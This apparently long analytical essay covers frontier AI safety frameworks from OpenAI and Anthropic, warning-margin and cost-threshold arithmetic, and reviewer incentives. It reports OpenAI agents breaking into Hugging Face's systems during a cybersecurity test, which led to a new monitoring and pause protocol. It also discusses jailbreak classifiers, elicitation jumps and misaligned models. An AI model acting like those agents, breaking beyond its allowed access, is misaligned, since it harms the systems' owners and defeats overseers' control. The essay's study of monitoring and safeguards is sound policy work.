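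Read literally, the wording also lets the halt end once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if it hasn't implemented them. The requirement to implement them has to come from the more general rule that a Critical model must have sufficient safeguards during development.

### OpenAI's unfinished revision

When OpenAI published this framework in April 2025, it expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, it announced a revision that would bring together safeguards across training and deployment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). But two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to place Astra at Critical and judge the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

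OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewrite since, so the April 2025 version is still in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Later documents suggest what the revision might contain. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company was working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would apply even if no one had determined that the model was over a threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards by stage: sandboxes during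 research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at release.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed an industry-wide standard, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor how the models work. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

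After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI set up a new monitoring system for training and evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it watches. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule settles who acts, how fast, and what they do when they aren't sure. OpenAI could be this precise partly because it had just seen how things could go wrong. People writing a protocol for a danger that hasn't arrived yet don't have that experience to draw on.

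### Safeguards that don't exist yet

Many companies base their security requirements on the security levels in a report about protecting model weights by RAND, an American think tank. Painter, METR's policy director, has helped many companies write their frameworks and describes these levels in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). The lower levels match ordinary commercial practice. Security level 3 (SL3) should be strong enough to deter hacking groups that don't work for a state, and higher levels are meant to deter states. Painter notes that people disagree about how far it is possible to deter states and how long a company could hold out against a determined one.

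In a 2024 report, RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the highest level, "is currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes this passage. The statement can't account for any improvements since 2024, but Karnofsky still relied on it in February 2026. He thought that if the best-resourced states made a company's weights a top target, the necessary measures would be so extreme that the company couldn't keep developing models quickly.

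Anthropic's earlier policy gave few details about the standards above ASL-3. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood it to require protection against state-backed theft at two higher thresholds, one for weapons and one for automated AI research. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models likely to cross these thresholds would arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by deploying models only in very limited settings.

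So Anthropic couldn't have put the safeguard in place at the speed it wanted to go. Under METR's original proposal, this is a reason to wait, since a developer shouldn't build what it can't protect. Karnofsky, who supported dropping Anthropic's pause commitment, argues that a company waiting alone would achieve little, because its competitors would carry on and governments wouldn't act over a model in the grey zone. A security engineer could agree with RAND about SL5 and still disagree with Karnofsky about whether Anthropic should have waited.

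Karnofsky had several reasons for supporting such a requirement. He expected companies to know what they could achieve and to object to anything they couldn't. He also thought some goals that looked impossible might turn out to be achievable, since nobody knew how soon powerful models would arrive. Even for goals that seemed hopeless on a short timeline, he thought it was useful to agree that they were desirable, start working towards them, and find another solution later if necessary. He hadn't expected people to treat the policy as a hard promise that would be very difficult to revise.

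The distant goals didn't produce the concentrated effort that ASL-3 had. Karnofsky says staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope they wouldn't have to meet the requirements soon.

Safeguards against misaligned models are in a similar state. Karnofsky notes that some of the main risks may not emerge until systems are highly advanced, so researchers have little to practise on beforehand. A developer can write that it will have reliable methods for controlling such a model, but it can't yet describe those methods in much detail.

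A safeguard can also exist but require more staff than the company can spare. Painter described AI startups that can reach the frontier of research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean moving the whole team from its current work to security. The same requirement might take only a small share of the staff at a company with thousands of employees, which makes it difficult to write one standard for the whole industry.

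### When staff disagree about what the standard means

Anthropic could attempt ASL-3 with existing technology, but people at the company disagreed about how much security the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, a goal that *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met this narrower version even without some of the measures it had worked hardest on.

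The main example was egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the company's systems. Model weights are very large files, so a low limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. A one-terabyte file takes less than two minutes to copy at ten gigabytes per second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte per second. Karnofsky considers the controls a pretty good bet and a reasonable use of effort, though he allows that others might disagree. But if the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders, the company probably didn't need the controls to meet it. If it did cover them, the controls were presumably not enough, since he thinks the company couldn't realistically have met it in time. Either way, the standard gave staff little help in deciding how much time to spend on the controls.

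An ambiguous standard is also hard to enforce. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. If a developer's employees disagree about whether its framework covers insiders, a court would have trouble deciding whether the developer had violated it.

More precise wording would settle such disputes, but it creates another problem. Karnofsky warns that when a requirement seems unreasonable to the people carrying it out, they may satisfy its letter and lose sight of its purpose. For example, a rule that sets a specific limit on outgoing data would be easy to check, but staff could meet it and still leave a thief another way to get the weights out that whoever wrote the rule hadn't thought of.

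### Choosing the right safeguard too early

A clear, achievable standard can still direct people to the wrong work, because its author has to choose it years before anyone knows which problems will matter most. In its work on ASL-3, Anthropic met one demanding target, but another may have taken effort away from more useful work.

The target that succeeded was resistance to jailbreaks in requests about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, systems that screen for particular kinds of dangerous use. They prioritized this work largely because the policy had put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. Staff also had to fit the classifiers into the production systems, keep them fast and cheap, and update them as those systems changed. They had to respond to customers whose harmless requests had triggered the classifiers, decide on requests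 for exemptions, and make sure that partners offering the models elsewhere used the same protections.

This needed help from many busy people, some of whom had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, some teams would have cared about the goal, others wouldn't have, and the defences would have stayed weak, as usually happens. The company also had to write a public report explaining why it thought it met the standard. When people later proposed changes to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the changes in the report's next update.

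Karnofsky's account is good evidence of how a written target can organise a company, but weaker evidence of how well the defences work, because he advised on the project and gives no measurements. He is also "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort. Moderate resistance to jailbreaks on many topics might have been better than high resistance on a few.

Karnofsky has similar doubts about security. Under ASL-3, Anthropic put a lot of effort into protecting model weights, and he worries that it may have underinvested in less exciting improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. Protecting weights matters most if weight theft is the main danger. If attackers are more likely to tamper with a training run or steal customers' data, ordinary good security throughout the company could help more.

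The differences between resisting jailbreaks and protecting the weights against states help explain why only the first was achievable. Anthropic was mainly trying to stop novices from getting help with weapons, and it could learn quickly from failures by hiring people to attack its filters, seeing which attacks worked, and fixing the filters. A state intelligence service has far more resources than a novice and can be patient. It may also leave no sign of a successful theft, so a company might learn about it only much later, if at all.

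Karnofsky concludes that a developer should choose targets that are ambitious, achievable and likely to remain beneficial if circumstances change. He compares this to running a five-kilometre race, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of such goals, which it can revise. Earlier policies derived their safeguards from an estimate of what would keep the risk low, and Karnofsky accepts that his method is incompatible with that. A company could therefore meet every goal on its roadmap and still leave an unacceptable risk, and it would then need some other rule to decide whether to continue.

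### How precisely do published frameworks specify the response?

Karnofsky's account covers one company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers all twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, most of whom work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, graded each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score.

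Their ideal is for a developer to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards. For example, if a model scored above a certain level on a test of laboratory advice, the filters would have to stop a certain share of expert attacks. The developer would also explain why stopping that share would keep the remaining risk below a level set in advance, and commit to pausing if it couldn't meet the standard.

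The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
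| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Response falls mostly under risk treatment, where the median score is 21 percent. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. The researchers found safeguards against loss of control especially underdeveloped, with companies typically describing open research questions instead of safeguards. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined level of tolerable risk, nobody can say exactly what "sufficient" safeguards should achieve.

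Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues worry that standards could then weaken across the industry, even if no company meant to lower its own by much.

The scores depend heavily on the criteria, which come from an earlier paper that shares an author, Siméon Campos, with the assessment. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, so low marks for a young industry aren't surprising. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company might do much more or much less than it has written down. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for a policy it has since replaced.

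The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because it uses only commitments that at least one company has already made. It is 54 percent, three times the median. This suggests that much of the vagueness in the frameworks was a choice, since technical uncertainty can't easily explain why eleven companies leave out something that the twelfth has specified. It doesn't prove that a single company could keep all of those commitments at once.

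Stelling and colleagues concede that some discretion may be sensible when the technology is uncertain. They suggest that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own practices than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. This matches Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic, where the policy was mainly valuable because everyone knew what the company was trying to do. The two accounts differ on how much this matters. A flexible plan may suit a company that trusts its own staff, but a regulator checking whether the company has kept its commitments needs a more definite one.

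### Which half is harder?

People disagree about whether the detection protocol or the response protocol is the weaker half of these policies. Some are fairly optimistic about detection, because they expect a developer that tests for a specific danger to notice signs of it before it fully arrives. They worry more about the response. Once a model can help someone make a weapon, its developer can no longer rely on the model's lack of skill and has to show that the safeguards will hold against everyone who tries to get around them.

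Others are less confident that developers will notice in time. In their view, nobody has worked out the probability behind "should notice", and it may be too low to depend on. The optimists see missed warnings as an engineering problem that staff can solve with a wide enough warning margin.

The doubters reply that, however wide the margin, there will be a period when the company is training a model that might cross the line and still has only the weaker protections. Suppose its researchers think there is a 10 percent chance that the next increase in scale will produce a model that crosses the line. No test has triggered a response, and it isn't obvious whether the company should go ahead. It would be safer to have the stronger protections working first, but then the company would be responding before the detection protocol required it to.

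Painter adds a reason to think the two problems are connected. Until recently, developers could mostly argue that their models were safe because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. He expected that argument to become harder to make for almost every threat. METR had tried to build research tasks that would take human experts eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in the first two hours. Once such tasks became too easy for models, developers would have to base their safety arguments on monitoring, internal controls and alignment, which Painter expected to be difficult and take a lot of work.

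If he is right, poor detection makes the response harder, because developers must rely on safeguards to argue that a model is safe whenever tests can't show that it is. OpenAI regards full safety cases for training, which would be structured, evidence-based arguments of this kind, as a goal. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

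Whether detection or response is harder seems to vary with the threat. In biology, detection has been the greater problem, because Anthropic built classifiers that it considered good enough but its models stayed in the grey zone. In cybersecurity, response looks like the greater problem, since OpenAI concluded that a model had reached the Critical level before it had published a revised standard for handling such models. For state theft of model weights, a developer could have a perfect test and still not know how to build the protection that the result called for.

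## How sure and how early must a warning be for the response to work?

A developer with a test for a dangerous capability and a set of safeguards still has to choose which test result triggers the safeguards. The right threshold depends on what the safeguards cost, how well they work and how long they take to build.

The arithmetic below shows how strong this dependence is. The error rates, costs and losses are invented, but the doubling times come from measurements reported in 2026.

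### How much certainty a response needs

Take a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 15 percent of safe ones. Before running it, the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the chance after each result:

- After an alarm: (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15), or about 37 percent.
- After no alarm: (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.85), or about 2.5 percent.

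In this example, a model that sets off an alarm on a fairly good test is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging a modest share of them produces more false alarms than true ones.

Whether 37 percent is enough depends on the response. Let C be the cost of responding, L the loss if the model is dangerous and nobody responds, and e the share of that loss the response prevents. If the probability of danger is p, a developer that does nothing expects to lose pL. A developer that responds pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. On average, responding is the cheaper choice when

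p > C / (eL)

Suppose the loss L is 20 and the response prevents all of it, so e is 1. A response costing 1, perhaps an extra set of filters, is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 5 percent. A response costing 10, perhaps a long pause, is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50 percent. An alarm that raises the probability to between 5 and 50 percent therefore justifies the filters but not the pause.

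If 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, the test flags 80 dangerous models and 135 safe ones. Pausing after every alarm would cost 2,150 and prevent losses of 1,600, so the developer would do better to ignore the test than to pause. Adding filters after every alarm would cost 215 and prevent the same losses.

Without the test, the filters would be worth putting on all 1,000 models, because 10 percent is already above the 5 percent threshold. The test lets the developer leave them off the 785 models that don't set off an alarm. It doesn't help with the decision to pause, because neither result would change that decision. For an alarm to make a pause worthwhile, a test that still caught 80 percent of dangerous models would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 9 percent of safe ones.

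The effectiveness of the response matters just as much. If it prevents only half the loss, the filters are worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 10 percent, and the pause is never worthwhile. Even if the developer were certain of the danger, it would give up 10 to avoid a loss of 10. Weaker safeguards require stronger evidence because each use achieves less, even though the danger is just as large. The developer would do better to look for a different response.

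Doctors have a version of this rule. In the 1970s and 80s, Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before the benefits of treating it outweigh the harms. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a form of this threshold that matches C/(eL). It is the harm of treatment divided by the product of the harm of the untreated disease and the share of that harm the treatment prevents. The paper adds a term for patients who weigh the two harms differently. It also reports that doctors haven't widely used the original model, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those at which they actually treat patients. Staff at an AI company might also depart from the rule, even if they agreed on every number in it.

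The medical rule applies when no further test is available. A developer facing a 37 percent chance of danger could run a second test before deciding on a pause. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, another alarm would raise the probability to about 76 percent, enough to justify a pause. But the mistakes may well be related. For example, two written biology tests could both overstate the danger if novices struggle mainly with hands-on work. A test different enough to avoid this would probably take longer to run.

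The harm a mistake would do also determines how much reassurance a developer needs before releasing a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than 1 divided by the loss ratio. The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If the ratio is 100 and the developer starts from even odds, a test with no harmful answers must reduce the odds a hundredfold to justify release.

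Kaur calculates how many independent prompts this would take, assuming that an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, the developer needs 915 prompts. If it gives one once in 10,000, the developer needs more than 92,000, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

Better testing can achieve more than a larger set of prompts. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign by skilled attackers succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If three independent campaigns all failed, that would be enough for the hundredfold reduction. These calculations concern how often a model produces harmful answers, not what it is capable of, but both questions require stronger evidence when mistakes are more serious.

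### How early the alarm has to sound

Even a perfectly reliable warning is of little use if the safeguards take too long to build. Imagine that a model scores just below the alert threshold on the day of a test. The developer won't test again until the next round, and after an alarm it still needs the full lead time to put its response in place. If scores double at a steady rate, the warning margin has to cover all the growth in between:

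warning margin = 2^((test interval + lead time) / doubling time)

The margin is a ratio here, so the developer divides the capability threshold by it to find the alert threshold.

With tests every three months and a lead time of six months, the margin between the alarm and the capability threshold has to cover nine months of growth. That margin is a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, if scores double every four months, and about 2.4 if they double every seven. If the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, the alarm would have to sound at about 8.4 hours in the faster case and 16.4 hours in the slower one.

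With a lead time of 24 months and a four-month doubling time, the margin grows to a factor of about 108, so the alarm for the 40-hour threshold would have to sound at 22 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, OpenAI's o3 at 121 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. All three would have set off the alarm, as would nearly every strong model since. The test would no longer separate one model from another, so the developer might as well start work on a fixed date.

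A developer warned two years early could still spend that time building the wrong safeguards, because it would have to choose them while the danger was remote. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says it is feasible to work out capability thresholds for current and near-future models. But it warns that rapid progress in AI makes it difficult to anticipate which mitigations will suit capabilities far beyond the current frontier.

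Testing more often helps, but it can't make up for a slow response. Even if the developer tested continuously, a six-month lead time would require a margin of 2.8 at the four-month doubling rate, and a 24-month lead time would require a margin of 64.

The margin must also cover the time people spend running tests and making decisions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Adding the month or so that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed for testing and a decision widens the margin in the example from 4.8 to 5.7. If the developer also wants two months for a follow-up test, the margin rises to 8, so greater certainty about each alarm requires an earlier first alarm.

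### Which doubling time should a developer use?

The four-month and seven-month figures are both realistic, and researchers have reported others. METR estimated doubling times for software tasks over three periods. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives two estimates of the doubling time, made three months apart. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports figures from the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models' cyberattack skills with the help of ten security professionals.

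The table shows the margin each doubling time implies for the nine-month and 27-month examples.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Margin for 9 months | Margin for 27 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: software tasks, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.6 | 18 |
| METR: software tasks, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 4.3 | 78 |
| METR: software tasks, since 2024 | 88.6 days | 8.5 | 620 |
| AISI: cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.2 | 10 |
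| AISI: cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 3.8 | 54 |
| Lyptus: cyberattack tasks, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 1.9 | 7 |
| Lyptus: cyberattack tasks, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 3.0 | 27 |

The choice of period in METR's figures changes the margin by a factor of about three for a nine-month wait and more than 30 for a 27-month wait. The effect grows with the wait because errors in the growth rate compound.

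The estimates can also go out of date faster than a company revises its policy. A developer that set its margin from AISI's November figure would have chosen 2.2, but by February it would have needed 3.8. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded the February trend. AISI couldn't yet tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

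Some of the variation comes from how the measurements are made. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though both calculations used mostly the same AI models. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

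The shorter doubling times are the safer choice for a developer that worries only about being late, but a wider margin causes more false alarms.

### An earlier alarm is a less certain one

Suppose the harm from a dangerous model builds up evenly over the year after its release, and the response takes six months. If the warning comes at release, the response can prevent only half the harm. If it comes six months earlier, the response can prevent all of it, but the developer has to judge the danger from an earlier version or a weaker model. More of its warnings will then be false, and if it had to give them two years before release, it would flag almost everything.

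The next table gives invented error rates for these three choices. As before, 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and each causes a loss of 20 if nobody responds. The last three columns show how much the developer saves in total by responding to every alarm, compared with never responding.

| When the alarm sounds | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance of danger after an alarm | Saving if C = 1 | Saving if C = 4 | Saving if C = 10 |
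|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 80% | 15% | 37% | 585 | −60 | −1,350 |
| Six months earlier | 95% | 40% | 21% | 1,445 | 80 | −2,650 |
| Two years earlier | 100% | 98% | 10% | 1,018 | −1,928 | −7,820 |

For a response costing 1, the alarm six months before release is clearly the best, even though almost four in five of its alarms are false. For a response costing 4, that alarm is barely worthwhile, and the other two cost more than they save. No alarm in the table justifies a response costing 10.

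If engineers could put the response costing 4 in place within one month, an alarm at release would leave time to prevent eleven twelfths of the loss, and its saving would rise from −60 to about 607. The earlier alarm would still save only 80, so the best place for the alert threshold would change even with the same tests.

If the response takes two years instead, only the earliest alarm comes soon enough to prevent any of the first year's harm. That alarm barely raises the probability of danger above the original 10 percent, so a response is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 2. This is a serious problem for slow, costly safeguards, such as protecting model weights against states, because they need the earliest warning, which provides the weakest justification for their cost.

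A developer can soften the conflict by holding a model back while it builds the safeguards. This prevents the harm from a late alarm but adds the cost of the delay to C. The developer can also have an early alarm trigger only the first, cheaper part of the work. Only the cost of that part then matters, provided the developer can stop if the danger doesn't appear.

Earthquake warnings involve the same trade-off, with much better data. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated an ideal system that knows the size and location of every earthquake at once but can't predict exactly how hard the ground will shake in a given place. They then varied how likely damaging shaking had to be before a user received an alert. For a user who suffers damage only in very strong shaking, they found:

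| Chance of damaging shaking needed for an alert | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% |

If the damage would cost 100 times as much as acting on an alert, this user does far better with a very sensitive alarm. Acting at a 5 percent chance reduces the user's costs by 80 percent, even though 79 percent of the alerts are false. Waiting for a 50 percent chance reduces them by only 28 percent. Someone who only has to get under a desk can tolerate many false alerts, but an emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant costs more than $250 million, so Minson and colleagues doubt that such warnings would be a good tool there. They also note that alerts for low levels of shaking are more likely to arrive in time.

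The researchers based their main results on a simulated catalogue of 10 million earthquakes, which was built from the statistics of real ones. AI developers have only a few dozen frontier models to learn from and no record of AI catastrophes to check their alarms against. They can copy the reasoning about costs but can't estimate the error rates nearly as well.

### How late might a test notice the danger?

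The warning-margin formula assumes that the first test after a model reaches the alert threshold will detect that it has done so. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically what happens when tests are less reliable than that.

They put all dangers on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. The tests at each level have a sensitivity, the rate at which they detect that an AI system has reached it. Evaluators take the highest danger they detect as a lower bound on the true danger. If the sensitivity is constant, the chance that they still haven't noticed a crossing is

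exp(−r × x)

where r is the sensitivity and x is how far past the threshold the system has gone. The model has no false alarms, and it leaves out the harm an AI system might do.

In the paper's first example, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by 1 with each step of AI progress. A sensitive set of tests detects the crossing half a step late on average. A set with a quarter of the sensitivity detects it 1.5 steps late and has a just under 10 percent chance of missing it altogether.

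They then cut the sensitivity of both sets sharply above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing is now about 10 percent for the better set and 40 percent for the weaker one. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, it is more than 80 percent for both.

The average delay for the weaker set falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when its harder tests get worse, because the average includes only the crossings that evaluators notice. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught dangerous models in the past could likewise overrate them, since its records wouldn't include the models they had missed.

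These results can be combined with the warning margin if we assume, as a simplification that Bova and colleagues don't make, that one step of progress is one four-month doubling. Ignoring the wait between tests, a developer that wants a 90 percent chance of an alarm with six months to spare would need a margin of about 6 with a test sensitivity of 2, and about 69 with a sensitivity of 0.5. These sensitivities reproduce the delays in the first example. A developer with poor tests can therefore need as early an alarm as one with a very slow response.

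Because the model has no false alarms, it can't show the downside of that early alarm, and more sensitive tests always look better. In practice, a developer can often raise a test's sensitivity by lowering the score at which an AI model is flagged, but this also flags more safe AI models. The two calculations are most useful together, since Bova's shows how a warning can come too late and the cost rule shows when it is too weak to act on.

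Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited testing budget between dangers near today's frontier and more severe ones. Evaluators who test only near the frontier may increasingly underestimate the danger as AI improves. If they test only around a distant threshold, they can't see models approaching it and may conclude from the lack of warnings that there is no hurry. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends testing at the critical level and within a margin of it, and agreeing on the threshold while designing the evaluation rather than debating it once results are coming in.

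Bova and colleagues stress that the numbers in their model are illustrations. They looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and concluded that working out the sensitivities of real tests from these evaluations would be challenging. Real dangers also don't fit on one scale. An AI system might be very good at finding software flaws and poor at biology, or become dangerous only through a combination of skills.

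### When progress comes in jumps

Both calculations assume fairly smooth progress, but capabilities can improve suddenly. If a developer has a warning margin of 4.8 and its next model scores five times as high as the last, the model can pass both the alert threshold and the capability threshold at once.

Capabilities can jump even between checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same model. After reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint. In three of ten attempts, it completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before.

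Better elicitation can have the same effect. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of one kind of software vulnerability. When other researchers gave the same model new tools and instructions, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer relying on the first result would have thought it had plenty of time to respond.

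Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object to the idea of a warning margin. Developers assume that a milder, measurable capability will appear well before the dangerous one. The gap may be smaller than developers expect, in which case more frequent tests could help. But a single advance might produce both capabilities at once, and then no margin would be wide enough. Barnett and Thiergart don't show how often this happens, so their argument is stronger evidence that the margin could fail than that it usually will.

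Jumps in capability also make it risky to tie the frequency of testing to the pace of progress. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind 10 percent on evaluation frequency, partly because the company never defined the "safety buffer" that is meant to guide how often it tests. They argue for testing on a fixed, frequent schedule, because by the time staff notice a jump, it may be too large for the mitigations they can prepare.

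A developer that misses a warning about misuse can still withhold the finished model, unless someone steals its weights. But a misaligned model can do harm before release, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that testing after training may not be enough. The warning for misalignment may therefore have to come before the dangerous model exists.

### What a growth trend leaves out

When task length doubles, danger doesn't necessarily double with it. AISI's main suite tests separate cybersecurity skills in self-contained setups, and its simulated networks have no active defenders. The institute says its trend doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold or how well models would do against defended systems. A model could also double its score several times without becoming much more useful to an attacker, then become dangerous when it gains one missing skill.

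METR also considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In the earlier example, it could measure a model at the 8.4-hour alert threshold but not at the 40-hour capability threshold. This is a good reason to have an alert threshold, although nobody could check whether the trend continued smoothly between the two thresholds.

A response can be slow without anyone being harmed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between major capability changes with the time needed to assess them and respond. Even if changes come faster than the developer can respond, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may delay deployment. The margin formula estimates how far capabilities will advance while the developer prepares, but whether that advance is dangerous depends on the safeguards already in place.

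The loss, L, is probably the least certain number. If it is 200 instead of 20, a pause costing 10 is worthwhile above a 5 percent probability of danger, so the 37 percent probability after an alarm easily justifies it. Filters costing 1 are worthwhile above half a percent, so the developer should use them even after the test finds nothing. An if-then commitment can suit people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, but they may still want opposite responses to a test result they agree on if one thinks the loss would be ten times as large as the other does.

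## Does a costly response distort the testing?

A finding that a model has reached a threshold can be expensive for the company, and the people who make that finding work for it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions on both capability and safeguards. They also proposed changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting an outside trust. Either of them could decide what the policy meant where its wording was unintentionally ambiguous.

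If a finding requires the company to pause while its competitors continue, these two people can avoid the pause by concluding that the model lacks the capability, redefining the threshold, or accepting weak safeguards as sufficient.

### How honest reviewers might lean one way

This can happen without greed or lying. In the earlier example, pausing meant giving up 10 to prevent a possible loss of 20, so it was worthwhile if the probability of danger was above 50 percent. But a company that pauses alone doesn't stop its competitors from releasing equally dangerous models. If its pause prevents only a tenth of the loss, the company gives up 10 to save at most 2, which is not worthwhile even if the danger is certain. A reviewer who believes this will think that a positive finding forces the company into a mistake.

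The evidence could often support either finding. A reviewer might order another test after a worrying result but not after a reassuring one, or side with the more sceptical of two experts. Each choice could look reasonable on its own.

The effect on the findings could still be large. The test in the earlier example catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 15 percent of safe ones. Assuming, as before, that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, reviewers who accept every alarm clear 20 dangerous models, and a cleared model has about a 2.5 percent chance of being dangerous. If they explain away half the alarms, they clear 60 dangerous models and the chance rises to about 6.7 percent. Outsiders who see only the findings can't tell whether the reviewers explained any alarms away.

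If this argument is right, companies should be more willing to report that a model has crossed a threshold when the response is easy to carry out. Anthropic's record fits that so far. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its model was dangerous, but the safeguards were ready, so the decision didn't force a pause. Before it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it never declared that a model had crossed the higher thresholds, for which it had no safeguards. This is weak evidence because its models may not have reached those thresholds.

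### Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic

Karnofsky describes the pressure at Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy had two high thresholds, one for helping state weapons programmes and one for automating AI research. Staff knew that finding that a model had reached either one could be extremely damaging to the company. The policy would then have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. But he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

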